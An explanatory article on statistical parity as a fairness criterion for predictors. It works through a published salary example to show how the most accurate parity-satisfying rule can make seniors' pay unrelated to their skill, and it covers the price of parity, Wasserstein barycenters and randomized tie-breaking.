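# Statistical parity and unconstrained prediction: why the parity-satisfying predictor can look less fair

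## Predicting skill, setting pay and comparing groups

Statistical parity, which computer scientists also call demographic parity or independence, is a fairness criterion for rules that predict something about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or how well an applicant will do a job. A rule satisfies it if the predictions have the same distribution in every protected group. These groups are defined by a protected attribute, which is a trait such as race, sex or age for which law or common morality restricts unequal treatment.

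Statistical parity is one of many competing fairness criteria. In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) sort these criteria into three families. Group criteria require that demographic groups have equal chances of a good result. Individual criteria require that people with similar characteristics get similar treatment. Causal criteria require that the protected attribute have no causal effect on the result. Statistical parity is a group criterion, and in their view arguably the simplest one.

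### The best prediction is an average

A predictor is a rule that uses known facts about a person (the features) to produce a numerical estimate of an unknown fact (the outcome). The usual measure of its accuracy is squared error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes multiplied by itself. The prediction error is the average of these squares over the population. Overestimates and underestimates of the same size count equally, but large misses count much more than small ones, since a miss of 4 adds sixteen times as much as a miss of 1.

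Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days each of three patients will stay after an operation. It knows only their age, diagnosis and surgeon, which are the same for all three. The patients will stay 2, 3 and 7 days, but a predictor has to give them all the same number because their features are identical.

| Prediction for all three | Squared errors | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1, 0, 16 | 5.67 |
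| 4 days | 4, 1, 9 | 4.67 |
| 5 days | 9, 4, 4 | 5.67 |

The winning prediction, 4 days, is the mean of 2, 3 and 7. It is wrong for every patient, because none of them stays 4 days.

The general argument is short, and the appendix of *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) has it in full. Take people with identical features, call their average outcome m, and let v be any prediction for them. Each person's miss is the sum of two parts, the outcome minus m and m minus v. The square of that sum consists of the square of each part plus twice their product. Now average over these people. The product drops out, because m minus v is the same for everyone and the distances of the outcomes from m, some positive and some negative, add up to zero. That leaves:

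average squared error = (average squared distance of outcomes from m) + (m − v)²

The first term does not depend on v, and the second is zero only when v equals m. For the three patients, the formula gives 4.67 + (4 − v)², which matches the table.

Statisticians call m the conditional expectation, or the expected outcome given the features. In *The Mathematics of Modeling the Future*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) states as a theorem that the conditional expectation has the smallest expected squared error among all forecasts that use the same information. This result is specific to squared error. If the hospital instead added up the number of days each prediction was off by, predicting 3 would be better than predicting 4, because the total error would be 5 days rather than 6.

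The words "a given body of information" matter too. Suppose a nurse finds that the patient who will stay 7 days has an infection. The hospital can now predict 7 days for that patient and 2.5 for each of the others. The prediction error falls from 4.67 to 0.17 because the hospital knows more about the same patients. The old prediction of 4 is the average of the three new ones. Noguer i Alonso makes the general point that things are unpredictable only relative to the information at hand.

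### When two groups get the same predictions

An employer who applies a predictor to everyone in a group gets one number for each person. The distribution of predictions shows how common each value is, but not who received it. One way to describe the distribution is the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives, for any number t, the share of the group whose prediction is t or lower. The CDF rises from 0 to 1 as t increases, and two groups with the same CDF have the same distribution.

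Predictions are independent of the protected attribute if knowing a person's group does not help in guessing that person's prediction. Equivalently, the predictions have the same CDF in every group, so for any t, the same share of each group has a prediction at or below t.

For yes/no decisions, statistical parity means equal selection rates. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) gives the example of a bank that approves 60% of loan applicants in one group and so should approve about 60% in the other. US employment guidelines contain a looser version, the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded, however, that those guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law.

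Numerical predictions need a stricter definition. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out that equal averages are not enough, because two groups can have the same average prediction but different distributions. For example, an employer might predict test scores for two groups of applicants. Everyone in the first group gets a prediction of 50, while half of the second group get 20 and half get 80. Both averages are 50, but if the employer interviews only people with predictions above 60, half of the second group gets an interview and nobody from the first does.

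Statistical parity for numerical predictions therefore requires the whole distributions to match. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu define it this way in *Fair Regression* (2019) and note that any cut-off applied to both groups then selects an equal share of each. The employer could move the cut-off from 60 to 30 or 75, and the two groups' selection rates would stay equal.

When the distributions do not match, the usual measure of the violation is the Kolmogorov distance (also known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). It is the largest gap between the two CDFs:

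Kolmogorov distance = the largest value, over all t, of |F₁(t) − F₀(t)|

Here F₁ and F₀ are the CDFs of the two groups. In the test-score example, nobody in the first group has a prediction of 40 or below, while half of the second group does, so the gap at t = 40 is 0.5. No other t gives a larger gap, so the distance is 0.5. The distance can range from 0 (exact parity) to 1. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) also defines an approximate form of parity that allows a distance up to some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the shares of the two groups at or below any given score may differ by up to five percentage points.

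The Kolmogorov distance depends on how many people in each group fall on either side of a line, but not on how far apart their predictions are. If everyone in one group had a prediction of 50 and everyone in the other 50.01, the distance would be 1, its maximum, even though the difference is negligible. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) instead measures violations with Wasserstein distances, which match the two groups percentile by percentile and use the size of the gaps. The simplest Wasserstein distance is the average gap, which is 0.01 for the two nearly identical groups and 30 for the groups in the test-score example. The choice of distance makes no difference for exact parity, the only kind the salary example concerns, because both distances are zero in the same cases.

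### What parity costs, and why people want it

A designer who wants a fair predictor commonly keeps the goal of a small prediction error and adds parity as a constraint. On the population used to fit the predictor, this cannot reduce the error, because the unconstrained predictor is already the best of all possible rules, including those that satisfy parity. For instance, if the hospital's managers banned predictions above 3 days, the best remaining choice would be 3, and the prediction error would rise from 4.67 to 5.67. The error stays the same when the unconstrained predictor already satisfies the constraint. (Rychener and colleagues write that the optimal value "decreases" under a fairness constraint, by which they mean that it gets worse.) The increase in prediction error that results from imposing parity is the price of parity. A parity constraint can sometimes improve accuracy on new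 data from a different population, or when the records measure the true outcome badly.

One reason to require parity despite its drawbacks is distrust of the records. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, recount how St George's Hospital Medical School built an automated system for screening applicants from records of earlier manual screening. The human screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which were more common among non-native speakers of English. The system came to link race, birthplace and address with rejection, and the link persisted after the applicants' English had improved. A predictor that reproduced those records perfectly would have reproduced their bias. Removing race from the inputs is a weak remedy, because the rest of a person's file often reveals it. Parity depends only on the predictions and the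 groups, so an auditor can check it without knowing anyone's true outcome. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, consider this property useful in fields such as employment and credit, where researchers have documented discrimination. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give the same property as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted parity. There are also moral arguments for parity, for example that it offsets past mistreatment.

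Because statistical parity does not depend on true outcomes, it does not require a predictor to pick out the most qualified people within a group, a drawback Gajane and Pechenizkiy also mention. A company could choose carefully among applicants from one group, select at random from the other, and still satisfy parity as long as it hired the same share of each.

### From prediction to pay

A prediction is an estimate, and a decision is an action based on it. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) uses separate symbols for a person's true outcome, the predicted outcome and the share of a resource that the person receives, and assumes that only the prediction is available when the decision is made. In many real settings, the decision comes well after the prediction. Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that has too many mortgage applications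 to investigate. It predicts which applicants will repay on time, investigates only those, and then grants or refuses each loan. If the bank predicted on-time repayment at the same rate for two groups, it would investigate the same share of each, but it might not grant mortgages at the same rate, since the investigators could still turn down a larger share of one group.

*End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction fairness, which concerns a predictor's statistical properties, from decision fairness, which concerns whether what people receive is just. It argues that achieving only one does not make the whole process fair. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) proposes enforcing fairness where it matters for the decision, instead of imposing a single requirement on all the scores.

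In the salary example, the employer's prediction of a candidate's skill determines the candidate's salary, with no interview or second opinion in between. There is also no cut-off, so any difference in predictions leads to a difference in pay. If the predictions for a group are random, that group's pay is random too.

The example comes from *Metrizing Fairness*, a preprint that Rychener and colleagues posted in 2022 and revised in 2024. In it, an employer predicts the skill of junior candidates (at most 40 years old) and senior candidates (over 40). Under the most accurate predictor that satisfies statistical parity, the seniors' pay is effectively random. Under the unconstrained predictor, which violates parity, every senior gets the same pay. Rychener and colleagues conclude that the parity predictor is not fairer "by any reasonable standard". The example raises the question of how a predictor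 can meet a fairness criterion exactly, lose accuracy by doing so, and still give older candidates salaries unrelated to their skill. It also raises the question of whether there is really no reasonable standard by which the parity predictor is fairer.

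## The salary example worked out

Every candidate in the example has a college grade, X, and an amount of work experience, S, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The letter A stands for the age group, with A = 1 for juniors and A = 0 for seniors, and p is the share of juniors among the candidates. A candidate's skill, Y, depends on the age group:

Y = X for juniors

Y = S for seniors

Rychener and colleagues write this as Y = AX + (1 − A)S, where A determines whether Y equals X or S. A junior's skill equals their grade, and a senior's skill equals their experience. The employer knows each candidate's grade and age group but not their experience, and so has full information about juniors' skill and none about seniors'. The preprint doesn't explain why an employer would know a 55-year-old's college grade but not their work history.

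Grades and experience are both uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. For example, a tenth of candidates have a grade between 0.3 and 0.4, and a tenth have one between 0.8 and 0.9. Grade, experience and age group are independent, so a senior with a high grade is no more likely than any other senior to have a lot of experience. Skill is therefore uniform in both age groups, and neither group is more skilled than the other.

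The preprint gives no salary scale, so the simplest reading is that the salary is the predicted skill, which is also a number from 0 to 1.

If X is uniform on this interval, its mean is 1/2. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the average of X² minus the square of the mean, or 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of the variance, 1/√12, or about 0.289.

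### The unconstrained predictor

As in the hospital example, the best prediction for each person is the average skill of people with the same grade and seniority. A junior's skill equals their grade, so the unconstrained predictor gives each junior their grade. Seniors with any given grade have skills anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2, so it predicts 1/2 for every senior.

It makes no errors on juniors. On seniors its error is S − 1/2, which has an average square of 1/12. Seniors are a share 1 − p of the candidates, so the overall prediction error is (1 − p)/12. With equally many juniors and seniors (p = 1/2), that is 1/24, or about 0.042.

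This rule violates statistical parity because juniors' predictions are spread evenly over the whole range, while every senior's prediction is 1/2. Half of the juniors and all of the seniors have predictions at or below 1/2, so the Kolmogorov distance is 0.5. In terms of pay, 40% of juniors earn more than 0.6 and another 40% earn less than 0.4, while no seniors fall in either range. Pay varies more among juniors, but the average is 1/2 in both groups.

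### Rules that satisfy parity

Parity is easy to achieve here because grades have the same distribution in both age groups, so any rule that uses the grade and ignores age gives both groups the same distribution of predictions. The constant predictor, which predicts 1/2 for everyone, also satisfies parity, with an error of 1/12 in both groups. It is as accurate for seniors as the unconstrained predictor, but it doesn't use what the employer knows about juniors.

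The employer could also pay everyone their grade. Juniors would then get exactly what their skill is worth, but seniors' pay would be independent of their skill. The average squared difference between two independent uniform quantities is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, so the seniors' error would be twice what it is under the constant predictor. At p = 1/2, the overall error would be 1/12, the same as for the constant predictor.

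The rule that Rychener and colleagues give as the best one under parity is a compromise between these two:

parity predictor = 1/2 + p(X − 1/2)

At p = 1/2, each candidate's salary is halfway between 1/2 and their grade. A candidate with a grade of 0.9 gets 0.7, and salaries run from 0.25 to 0.75.

We can derive this formula by assuming that the employer's files omit the age group. Among people with a grade of x, a share p are juniors with a skill of x, and a share 1 − p are seniors with an average skill of 1/2. Their average skill is px + (1 − p)/2, which is the formula above rearranged. The parity predictor is thus the most accurate predictor that doesn't use age group.

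That alone does not make it the most accurate predictor under parity. Statistical parity allows a rule to use age as long as the two distributions of predictions are the same, and a rule with more information might be more accurate. Rychener and colleagues state the result but leave out the proof, which they call "a tedious but routine calculation", though it can be done in a few lines.

### Why no rule under parity does better

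Take any rule at all, including one that uses age or tosses coins. Averaged over all candidates, the formula for squared error from the hospital example becomes:

error of the rule = (1 − p)/12 + average squared gap from the unconstrained predictor

The last term is the excess error, and the task is to make it as small as parity allows. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) uses the same equality between excess error and average squared distance, and notes that the equality depends on using squared error.

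Now suppose the rule satisfies parity. Its predictions for juniors and for seniors then have the same mean, m, and the same standard deviation, s.

For seniors, the unconstrained predictor is always 1/2. The average squared gap between predictions with mean m and standard deviation s and the fixed number 1/2 is:

seniors' gap = (m − 1/2)² + s²

For juniors, the unconstrained predictor is the grade. Let u be the prediction minus m, and w the grade minus 1/2, so that both average zero. The gap is then (m − 1/2) + (u − w), and its average square is:

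juniors' gap = (m − 1/2)² + s² + 1/12 − 2 × (average of uw)

The average of uw is large when high predictions go to juniors with high grades, but it has a ceiling. It cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, s/√12, which is the same as saying that a correlation cannot exceed 1. (To see why, divide u by s and w by 1/√12. The average squared difference between the results is 2 minus twice the correlation, and an average of squares cannot be negative.) With the average of uw at its ceiling, the last three terms form a perfect square:

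juniors' gap ≥ (m − 1/2)² + (s − 1/√12)²

Juniors have weight p and seniors have weight 1 − p, so:

excess error ≥ (m − 1/2)² + (1 − p)s² + p(s − 1/√12)²

The right-hand side shows the conflict between the groups. The best spread for the seniors' predictions is zero, and the best spread for the juniors' is 0.289, but parity requires a single spread for both. Multiplying out and regrouping gives:

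excess error ≥ (m − 1/2)² + (s − p/√12)² + p(1 − p)/12

Neither square can be negative, and both are zero only when m = 1/2 and s = p/√12. So no rule that satisfies parity can have an excess error below p(1 − p)/12.

The parity predictor reaches this bound. Its mean is 1/2. Its standard deviation is p times that of the grades, which is p/√12. Among juniors it rises in a straight line with the grade, so the correlation is 1 and the average of uw is at its ceiling. The price of parity is therefore p(1 − p)/12, and the total error is:

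(1 − p)/12 + p(1 − p)/12 = (1 − p²)/12

At p = 1/2, this is 0.0625. The seniors' part of the calculation depends only on the mean and spread of their predictions, not on which senior gets which prediction, so other rules can have the same error.

The proof uses only two of parity's requirements, that the groups' predictions have equal means and equal standard deviations. The unconstrained predictor already has equal means, so all the added prediction error under parity comes from forcing the groups' predictions to have the same spread.

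More general results lead to the same number. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) splits the least possible squared error under parity into a part due to limited information and a part due to the parity constraint. In the salary example, these are (1 − p)/12 and p(1 − p)/12. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the part due to parity. For two groups, it is p(1 − p) times the average squared gap between the unconstrained predictions at the same percentile of each group. At the 90th percentile, for example, the junior's prediction is 0.9 and the senior's is 0.5. The average squared gap across all percentiles is 1/12, which gives p(1 − p)/12. This is only a check, because the theorem assumes that predictions do not concentrate on single values, and the seniors' unconstrained predictions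 are all exactly 1/2.

### The error printed in the preprint

Rychener and colleagues print a different expression for the error of the parity predictor. In the notation used here, it is:

(1 − p)/(12p) × (1 + 10p − 9p² + 4p³) + p(1 − p)²/12

At p = 1/2 the expression is about 0.365. This cannot be the smallest error under parity, because the constant predictor also satisfies parity and its error is only 0.083. At p = 0.1 the expression is about 1.44. No predictor in this example can have an error that large, because skills and predictions both lie between 0 and 1 and the squared error is therefore at most 1.

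The mistake appears to be in the part for seniors. The last term, p(1 − p)²/12, is the juniors' contribution to the parity predictor's error, so the rest should equal the seniors' contribution, (1 − p)(1 + p²)/12. At p = 1/2, the printed version implies an average squared error of 0.708 for seniors. But with salaries between 0.25 and 0.75, no prediction can be off by more than 0.75, so the squared error can't exceed 0.5625.

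The mistake affects the calculation of how much parity raises the error, but not the formula for the predictor or the claim that parity raises the error at all. At p = 1/2, the printed expression gives an error almost nine times as large as without parity, while the correct error is 1.5 times as large.

### Who bears the loss of accuracy

The table shows the prediction errors of the three rules when there are as many juniors as seniors.

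| Rule | Overall | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained predictor | 0.042 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Parity predictor | 0.0625 | 0.021 | 0.104 |
| Constant predictor | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Parity makes the predictions less accurate for both groups. Juniors' predicted salaries move towards the middle, so the most skilled juniors get less than their skill is worth and the least skilled get more. Seniors' predicted salaries move away from the middle, but in directions unrelated to their skill. The constant predictor would be more accurate for seniors, and the parity predictor has a smaller overall error only because it keeps some of the information in the juniors' grades.

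Average pay is 1/2 for both juniors and seniors under all three rules, so the employer's total wage bill is also the same. Comparing the two groups' average salaries would not distinguish the rules.

The shares of the two groups matter a great deal. Parity adds (1 − p)²/12 to the juniors' error and p²/12 to the seniors' error, so the smaller group has the larger loss per person:

| Share of juniors | Salary range under parity | Overall error without parity | Overall error with parity | Added error, juniors | Added error, seniors |
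|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.0825 | 0.0675 | 0.0008 |
| 50% | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.0625 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 90% | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.0008 | 0.0675 |

When nine in ten candidates are juniors, the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity leaves juniors' pay almost unchanged and spreads seniors' pay almost as widely as juniors'. When only one in ten is a junior, nearly everyone gets the same salary, and juniors' grades hardly affect their pay. Parity adds the most error in absolute terms when p, the share of juniors, is 1/2. As a proportion of the original error, the increase equals p, so it keeps growing with the share of juniors, and at 90% the error nearly doubles.

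### Four candidates

The averages hide what happens to particular people. Here are two juniors and two seniors, again with p = 1/2:

| Candidate | Skill | Pay, unconstrained | Pay, parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, grade 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Junior, grade 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Senior, grade 0.9, experience 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Senior, grade 0.1, experience 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

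Under parity, the more skilled junior still earns more than the less skilled one, but the difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4. The two seniors earn the same without parity, but with it the less skilled one earns more than twice as much as the more skilled one. Parity also leaves a gap between equally skilled people in different age groups. The junior with a grade of 0.9 earns 0.4 more than the equally skilled senior with experience of 0.9 under both rules.

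These two seniors are an unfavourable pair, since both have misleading grades. For a senior with a grade of 0.9 and experience of 0.9, the prediction would move from 0.5 to 0.7, closer to the correct salary. At p = 1/2, parity brings predictions closer to true skill for 7 in 16 seniors (about 44%) and moves them further away for the other 9 in 16, adding more error than it removes. Predictions get worse for all juniors except those whose grade is exactly 1/2.

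Rychener and colleagues warn that parity in this example "does not necessarily improve the well-being" of the protected group. If well-being means pay, half of each group earns more than before and half earns less. Juniors with grades below 1/2 gain and those with grades above 1/2 lose, while the reverse is true for seniors.

### Pay as a lottery

Rychener and colleagues accept that the parity predictor gives juniors and seniors the same chance of earning a salary in any given range, as statistical parity requires. At p = 1/2, for example, a fifth of each group earns between 0.6 and 0.7. Under the unconstrained predictor, a tenth of juniors and no seniors are in that range.

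Under parity, pay is perfectly correlated with skill among juniors but independent of skill among seniors, so a senior with experience of 0.9 has the same chance of a high salary as one with experience of 0.1. Rychener and colleagues object that a high salary for a senior is therefore "tantamount to winning a lottery". The unconstrained predictor seems fairer to them because it treats all seniors equally.

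They also call the seniors' predictions "purely random", but the predictions are random only in relation to skill. The employer applies a fixed formula to each senior's college grade, so two seniors with the same grade always get the same salary.

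## Where the random pay comes from

In the salary example, parity forces the employer to pay seniors different amounts, even though nothing in their files shows which of them are skilled. The published rule sets each senior's pay using college grades, but other rules unrelated to grades would work equally well. A general theorem about prediction under parity helps explain why the employer can choose among these rules.

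### Averaging the groups percentile by percentile

Chzhen and colleagues, whose formula for the price of parity agreed with the direct calculation above, also worked out which predictor achieves that price. Suppose a company predicts the market salary of every worker in two groups, and the larger group makes up 70% of the workforce. The worker at the 80th percentile of the larger group has a predicted salary of $50,000, while the worker at the 80th percentile of the smaller group has one of $40,000. The best predictor under parity gives both workers the weighted average:

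0.7 × 50,000 + 0.3 × 40,000 = 47,000

Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, and people at the same percentile in each group get the same prediction. The distribution of predictions is therefore the same in both groups.

To write this as a formula for juniors and seniors, let u be a person's rank, meaning the share of their own group whose unconstrained prediction is at or below theirs. Let Q₁(u) and Q₀(u) be the unconstrained predictions at rank u among juniors and among seniors. (Statisticians call Q the quantile function. It is the CDF read backwards, from a share to a value.) Then:

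best prediction under parity = p × Q₁(u) + (1 − p) × Q₀(u)

The resulting distribution is the Wasserstein barycenter of the two groups' distributions, which is their average taken percentile by percentile. If everyone in one group had a prediction of 40 and everyone in an equally large group had 60, the barycenter would have everyone at 50, whereas pooling the groups would leave half the people at 40 and half at 60.

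At the 80th percentile of each group in the company example, workers in the larger group lose $3,000 each and workers in the smaller group gain $7,000 each. There are 70 workers from the larger group for every 30 from the smaller, so the gains and losses cancel. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, point out that the average prediction always stays the same, so an employer who pays people their predicted salary has the same total wage bill as before.

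### Why keeping the ranks is best

Any rule's extra error is the average squared difference between its predictions and those of the unconstrained predictor. Under parity, both groups must receive the same distribution of predictions, so the designer must choose that distribution and decide who gets which prediction.

It is best to assign the predictions available under parity in the same order as the unconstrained predictions. Suppose two juniors have unconstrained predictions of 0.3 and 0.9, and the predictions available under parity are 0.4 and 0.6. Keeping the order gives squared gaps of 0.01 and 0.09, or 0.10 in total. Swapping the two juniors gives squared gaps of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.34 in total.

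Each percentile needs one prediction that is as close as possible to both groups' unconstrained predictions. Under squared error, that prediction is the weighted mean of the two, for the same reason that 4 days was the best prediction for the three hospital patients.

The price follows from this. Let d be the gap between a junior's and a senior's unconstrained predictions at the same percentile. The weighted mean is (1 − p)d away from the junior's prediction and pd away from the senior's. Weighting the squares by the sizes of the groups gives:

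p × (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) × p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

The average of d² over all percentiles is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, written W₂². This distance is the root-mean-square version of the simpler Wasserstein distance described earlier, which averages the gaps without squaring them. So for two groups:

price of parity = p(1 − p) × W₂²

In the salary example, W₂² is 1/12, which gives the same price as before, p(1 − p)/12.

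### Seniors have no ranks

The formula also gives the right salary for each junior. For example, a junior with a grade of 0.9 has a rank of 0.9. With equal numbers of juniors and seniors, the prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, which matches the published rule.

It fails for seniors. All of them have an unconstrained prediction of 1/2, so for each senior the share of the group at or below their own prediction is 100%. The formula puts every senior at the top rank, u = 1, and gives all of them the same salary:

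p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/2 = (1 + p)/2

At p = 1/2 this is 0.75, the highest salary on the scale. Almost every junior earns less, so the formula for exact parity produces a Kolmogorov distance of 1 between the groups, the largest possible violation of parity. The distance was only 0.5 under the unconstrained predictor.

The choice of the top of the scale is arbitrary. If a person's rank were the share of the group strictly below them, every senior would have a rank of 0 and a salary of 0.25. A rank halfway between 0 and the top of the scale would return their salary to 0.5. None of these conventions can produce parity, because parity requires seniors' salaries to differ, and a formula whose only input is the unconstrained prediction gives equal salaries to people with equal predictions.

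Chzhen and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that each group's predictions have a density, meaning that they spread out smoothly and no single value belongs to a noticeable share of the group. Hu and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption by requiring distributions without "atoms", the technical term for values that do belong to a noticeable share, such as the large atom formed by the seniors.

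The extra error that parity requires and the common distribution of salaries don't depend on the assumption, as the direct proof showed, but the theorem's rule for who gets which salary does. If two seniors both have unconstrained predictions of 0.5, and the available predictions are again 0.4 and 0.6, both squared gaps are 0.01 whichever senior gets the higher prediction. So although swapping the two juniors more than tripled the extra error, swapping the seniors doesn't change it.

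### Noise that decides a salary

Chzhen and colleagues also provide an algorithm for real data, where ties are common. It applies any trained predictor to a sample of people from each group and sorts each group's predictions. It doesn't require these people's true outcomes. For a new person, it finds their prediction's position in their own group's list, looks up the predictions at the same relative position in both groups' lists, and takes the weighted average.

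To break ties, the algorithm first adds a small random number, drawn uniformly between −σ and σ, to each prediction. Chzhen and colleagues recommend a very small σ, such as 0.00001, so that the noise does not affect the predictor's quality.

The noise can shift a junior's rank by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, but it entirely determines how seniors rank against each other. Suppose two seniors both have an unconstrained prediction of 0.5, and one draws +0.000008 while the other draws −0.000008. Of all possible draws, 90% are at or below the first number and 10% are at or below the second. At p = 1/2, the first senior therefore gets about 0.7 and the second about 0.3. The difference in pay is 25,000 times as large as the difference in noise. A smaller σ would not reduce the difference in pay, because only the order of the draws matters.

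This algorithm draws each senior's salary at random. A senior who went through it twice with the same file would probably get a different salary the second time, which could not happen under the published rule.

The noise also makes the algorithm's fairness guarantee possible. For any population and any starting predictor, the expected Kolmogorov distance between the groups is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller group's sample. With 10,000 people in that sample, the bound is about 0.06. Chzhen and colleagues also prove that the algorithm's predictions approach the best ones as the samples grow. That proof assumes a limit on how densely a group's predictions can cluster, and they believe this assumption is necessary. The salary example has no such limit, so only the parity guarantee applies to it.

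On real data, the algorithm achieved near-parity with a moderate increase in error. In one test, Chzhen and colleagues predicted the grades of participants in a US survey of young people, with race as the protected attribute. Compared with an unconstrained random forest, which averages many decision trees, their method reduced the Kolmogorov distance from 0.55 to 0.03 and raised the prediction error from 0.055 to 0.070. Averages like these do not measure how many people owed their position to the noise.

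### Many rules with the same error

Since the order of the seniors does not affect the error, the employer has many equally good rules to choose from. Juniors' pay is the same under all of them, 1/2 + p(X − 1/2), but seniors' pay can follow any of these formulas:

- by grade: 1/2 + p(X − 1/2)
- by reversed grade: 1/2 − p(X − 1/2)
- by draw: 1/2 + p(U − 1/2), where U is a random number between 0 and 1

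Under all three rules, seniors' salaries are uniform between (1 − p)/2 and (1 + p)/2, just like juniors', so parity holds exactly. Seniors' pay is also independent of their skill under each rule, so their average squared error is the variance of their skill plus the variance of their pay, 1/12 + p²/12.

For the two seniors from the earlier table, with p = 1/2, the rules give these salaries:

| Senior | Skill | By grade | By reversed grade | By draw |
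|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0.9, experience 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Grade 0.1, experience 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 |

The reversed rule is much more accurate for these two people, but it would be much less accurate for two seniors whose grades matched their experience. Across all seniors, the two rules are equally accurate. Any senior who gains from parity under one rule loses the same amount under the other, unless their grade is exactly 1/2.

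The employer could set seniors' pay in infinitely many other ways. For example, it could ignore the first decimal digit of a senior's grade and set pay by the remaining digits, so that a senior with a grade of 0.49 would earn nearly the maximum and one with 0.50 the minimum. Those digits are also uniform and unrelated to seniors' skill, so the error and the distribution of pay would again be the same.

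Rychener and colleagues call the published rule "the optimal SP-fair hypothesis" (SP stands for statistical parity), but the reversed-grade rule is equally optimal because they allow predictors to use both the grade and the age group. Statistical parity and accuracy together determine how much seniors' pay must vary and how much error that variation adds, but not which seniors are paid well.

The reversed rule uses a candidate's age group, because a high grade raises a junior's pay and lowers a senior's. If the employer had to use an age-blind predictor, which does not take age group as an input, seniors would get the same salary as juniors with the same grade, and the published rule would be the only optimal one. Seniors' pay would no longer depend on an arbitrary choice by the employer, but it would still have nothing to do with their skill. Even slight information about seniors' experience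 would also break the ties, though it would not make the ranking of seniors reliable.

### Choosing borderline applicants by lot

The same problem arises with yes/no decisions. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, give a small example in which the best rule under parity has to select some people at random. Their example consists of probabilities, which are easier to follow as a pool of 120 applicants:

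| Applicants | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly unqualified | 30 | 30 |
| Even chance of being qualified | 40 | 0 |
| Certainly qualified | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 50 |

In group 2, the best choice is to select the 20 qualified applicants and reject the other 30, for a selection rate of 40%. Parity requires the same rate in group 1, or 28 people out of 70. All 28 should come from the 40 borderline applicants, since the other 30 are certainly unqualified. Nothing in the borderline applicants' files tells them apart, so the predictor selects each with a probability of 28/40, or 7/10.

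Parity does not reduce accuracy in this case. A decision about a borderline applicant has an even chance of being wrong whether the employer says yes or no, so any rule makes an average of 20 wrong decisions about those 40 people, including the best rule without parity and the rule with the lottery. In the salary example, however, spreading out the seniors' predictions added to the error, because squared error rises with any move away from 1/2.

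Without a lottery, parity would lead to more wrong decisions. A rule that treats identical files identically must select all 40 borderline applicants or none of them. If it also rejects the unqualified, group 1's selection rate is either 57% or 0%, and neither matches 40%. Such a rule can achieve exact parity only by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone. Rejecting everyone is better, but it leads to an average of 40 wrong decisions, twice as many as with the lottery.

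If the employer selects all the borderline applicants, the gap between the groups' selection rates is 40/70 − 20/50 = 12/70, or about 17 percentage points. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic note that randomisation is still necessary whenever the tolerated gap is smaller than this.

Their own algorithm makes some decisions at random. Each group has a threshold, and the algorithm rejects applicants who score well below it and accepts those who score well above it. In a narrow band next to the threshold, the probability of acceptance rises gradually from 0 to 1. More recent methods also use chance. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) adjusts an existing classifier to approximately satisfy parity and two other group criteria at the same time. It chooses at random between several thresholds for each group, while keeping the expected number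 of changed decisions as low as possible. For numerical predictions, *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) uses a predictor that assigns each person a probability distribution instead of a single number, and draws the person's prediction from it.

Randomness is unnecessary if there are no ties. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) study yes/no decisions and assume that applicants' probabilities of being qualified are spread smoothly within each group. The most accurate rule that satisfies parity is then unique and uses a fixed threshold for each group. They make this assumption to avoid breaking ties between people with equal probabilities.

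### Hired for long hair

Irrelevant traits can also determine who benefits from parity when the employer has useful information about everyone. Lipton and colleagues showed this with simulated hiring data on 2,000 people, training the classifiers on 70% of them and testing on the rest. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and a candidate with slightly more than ten years had an even chance of getting the job. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had not affected past hiring.

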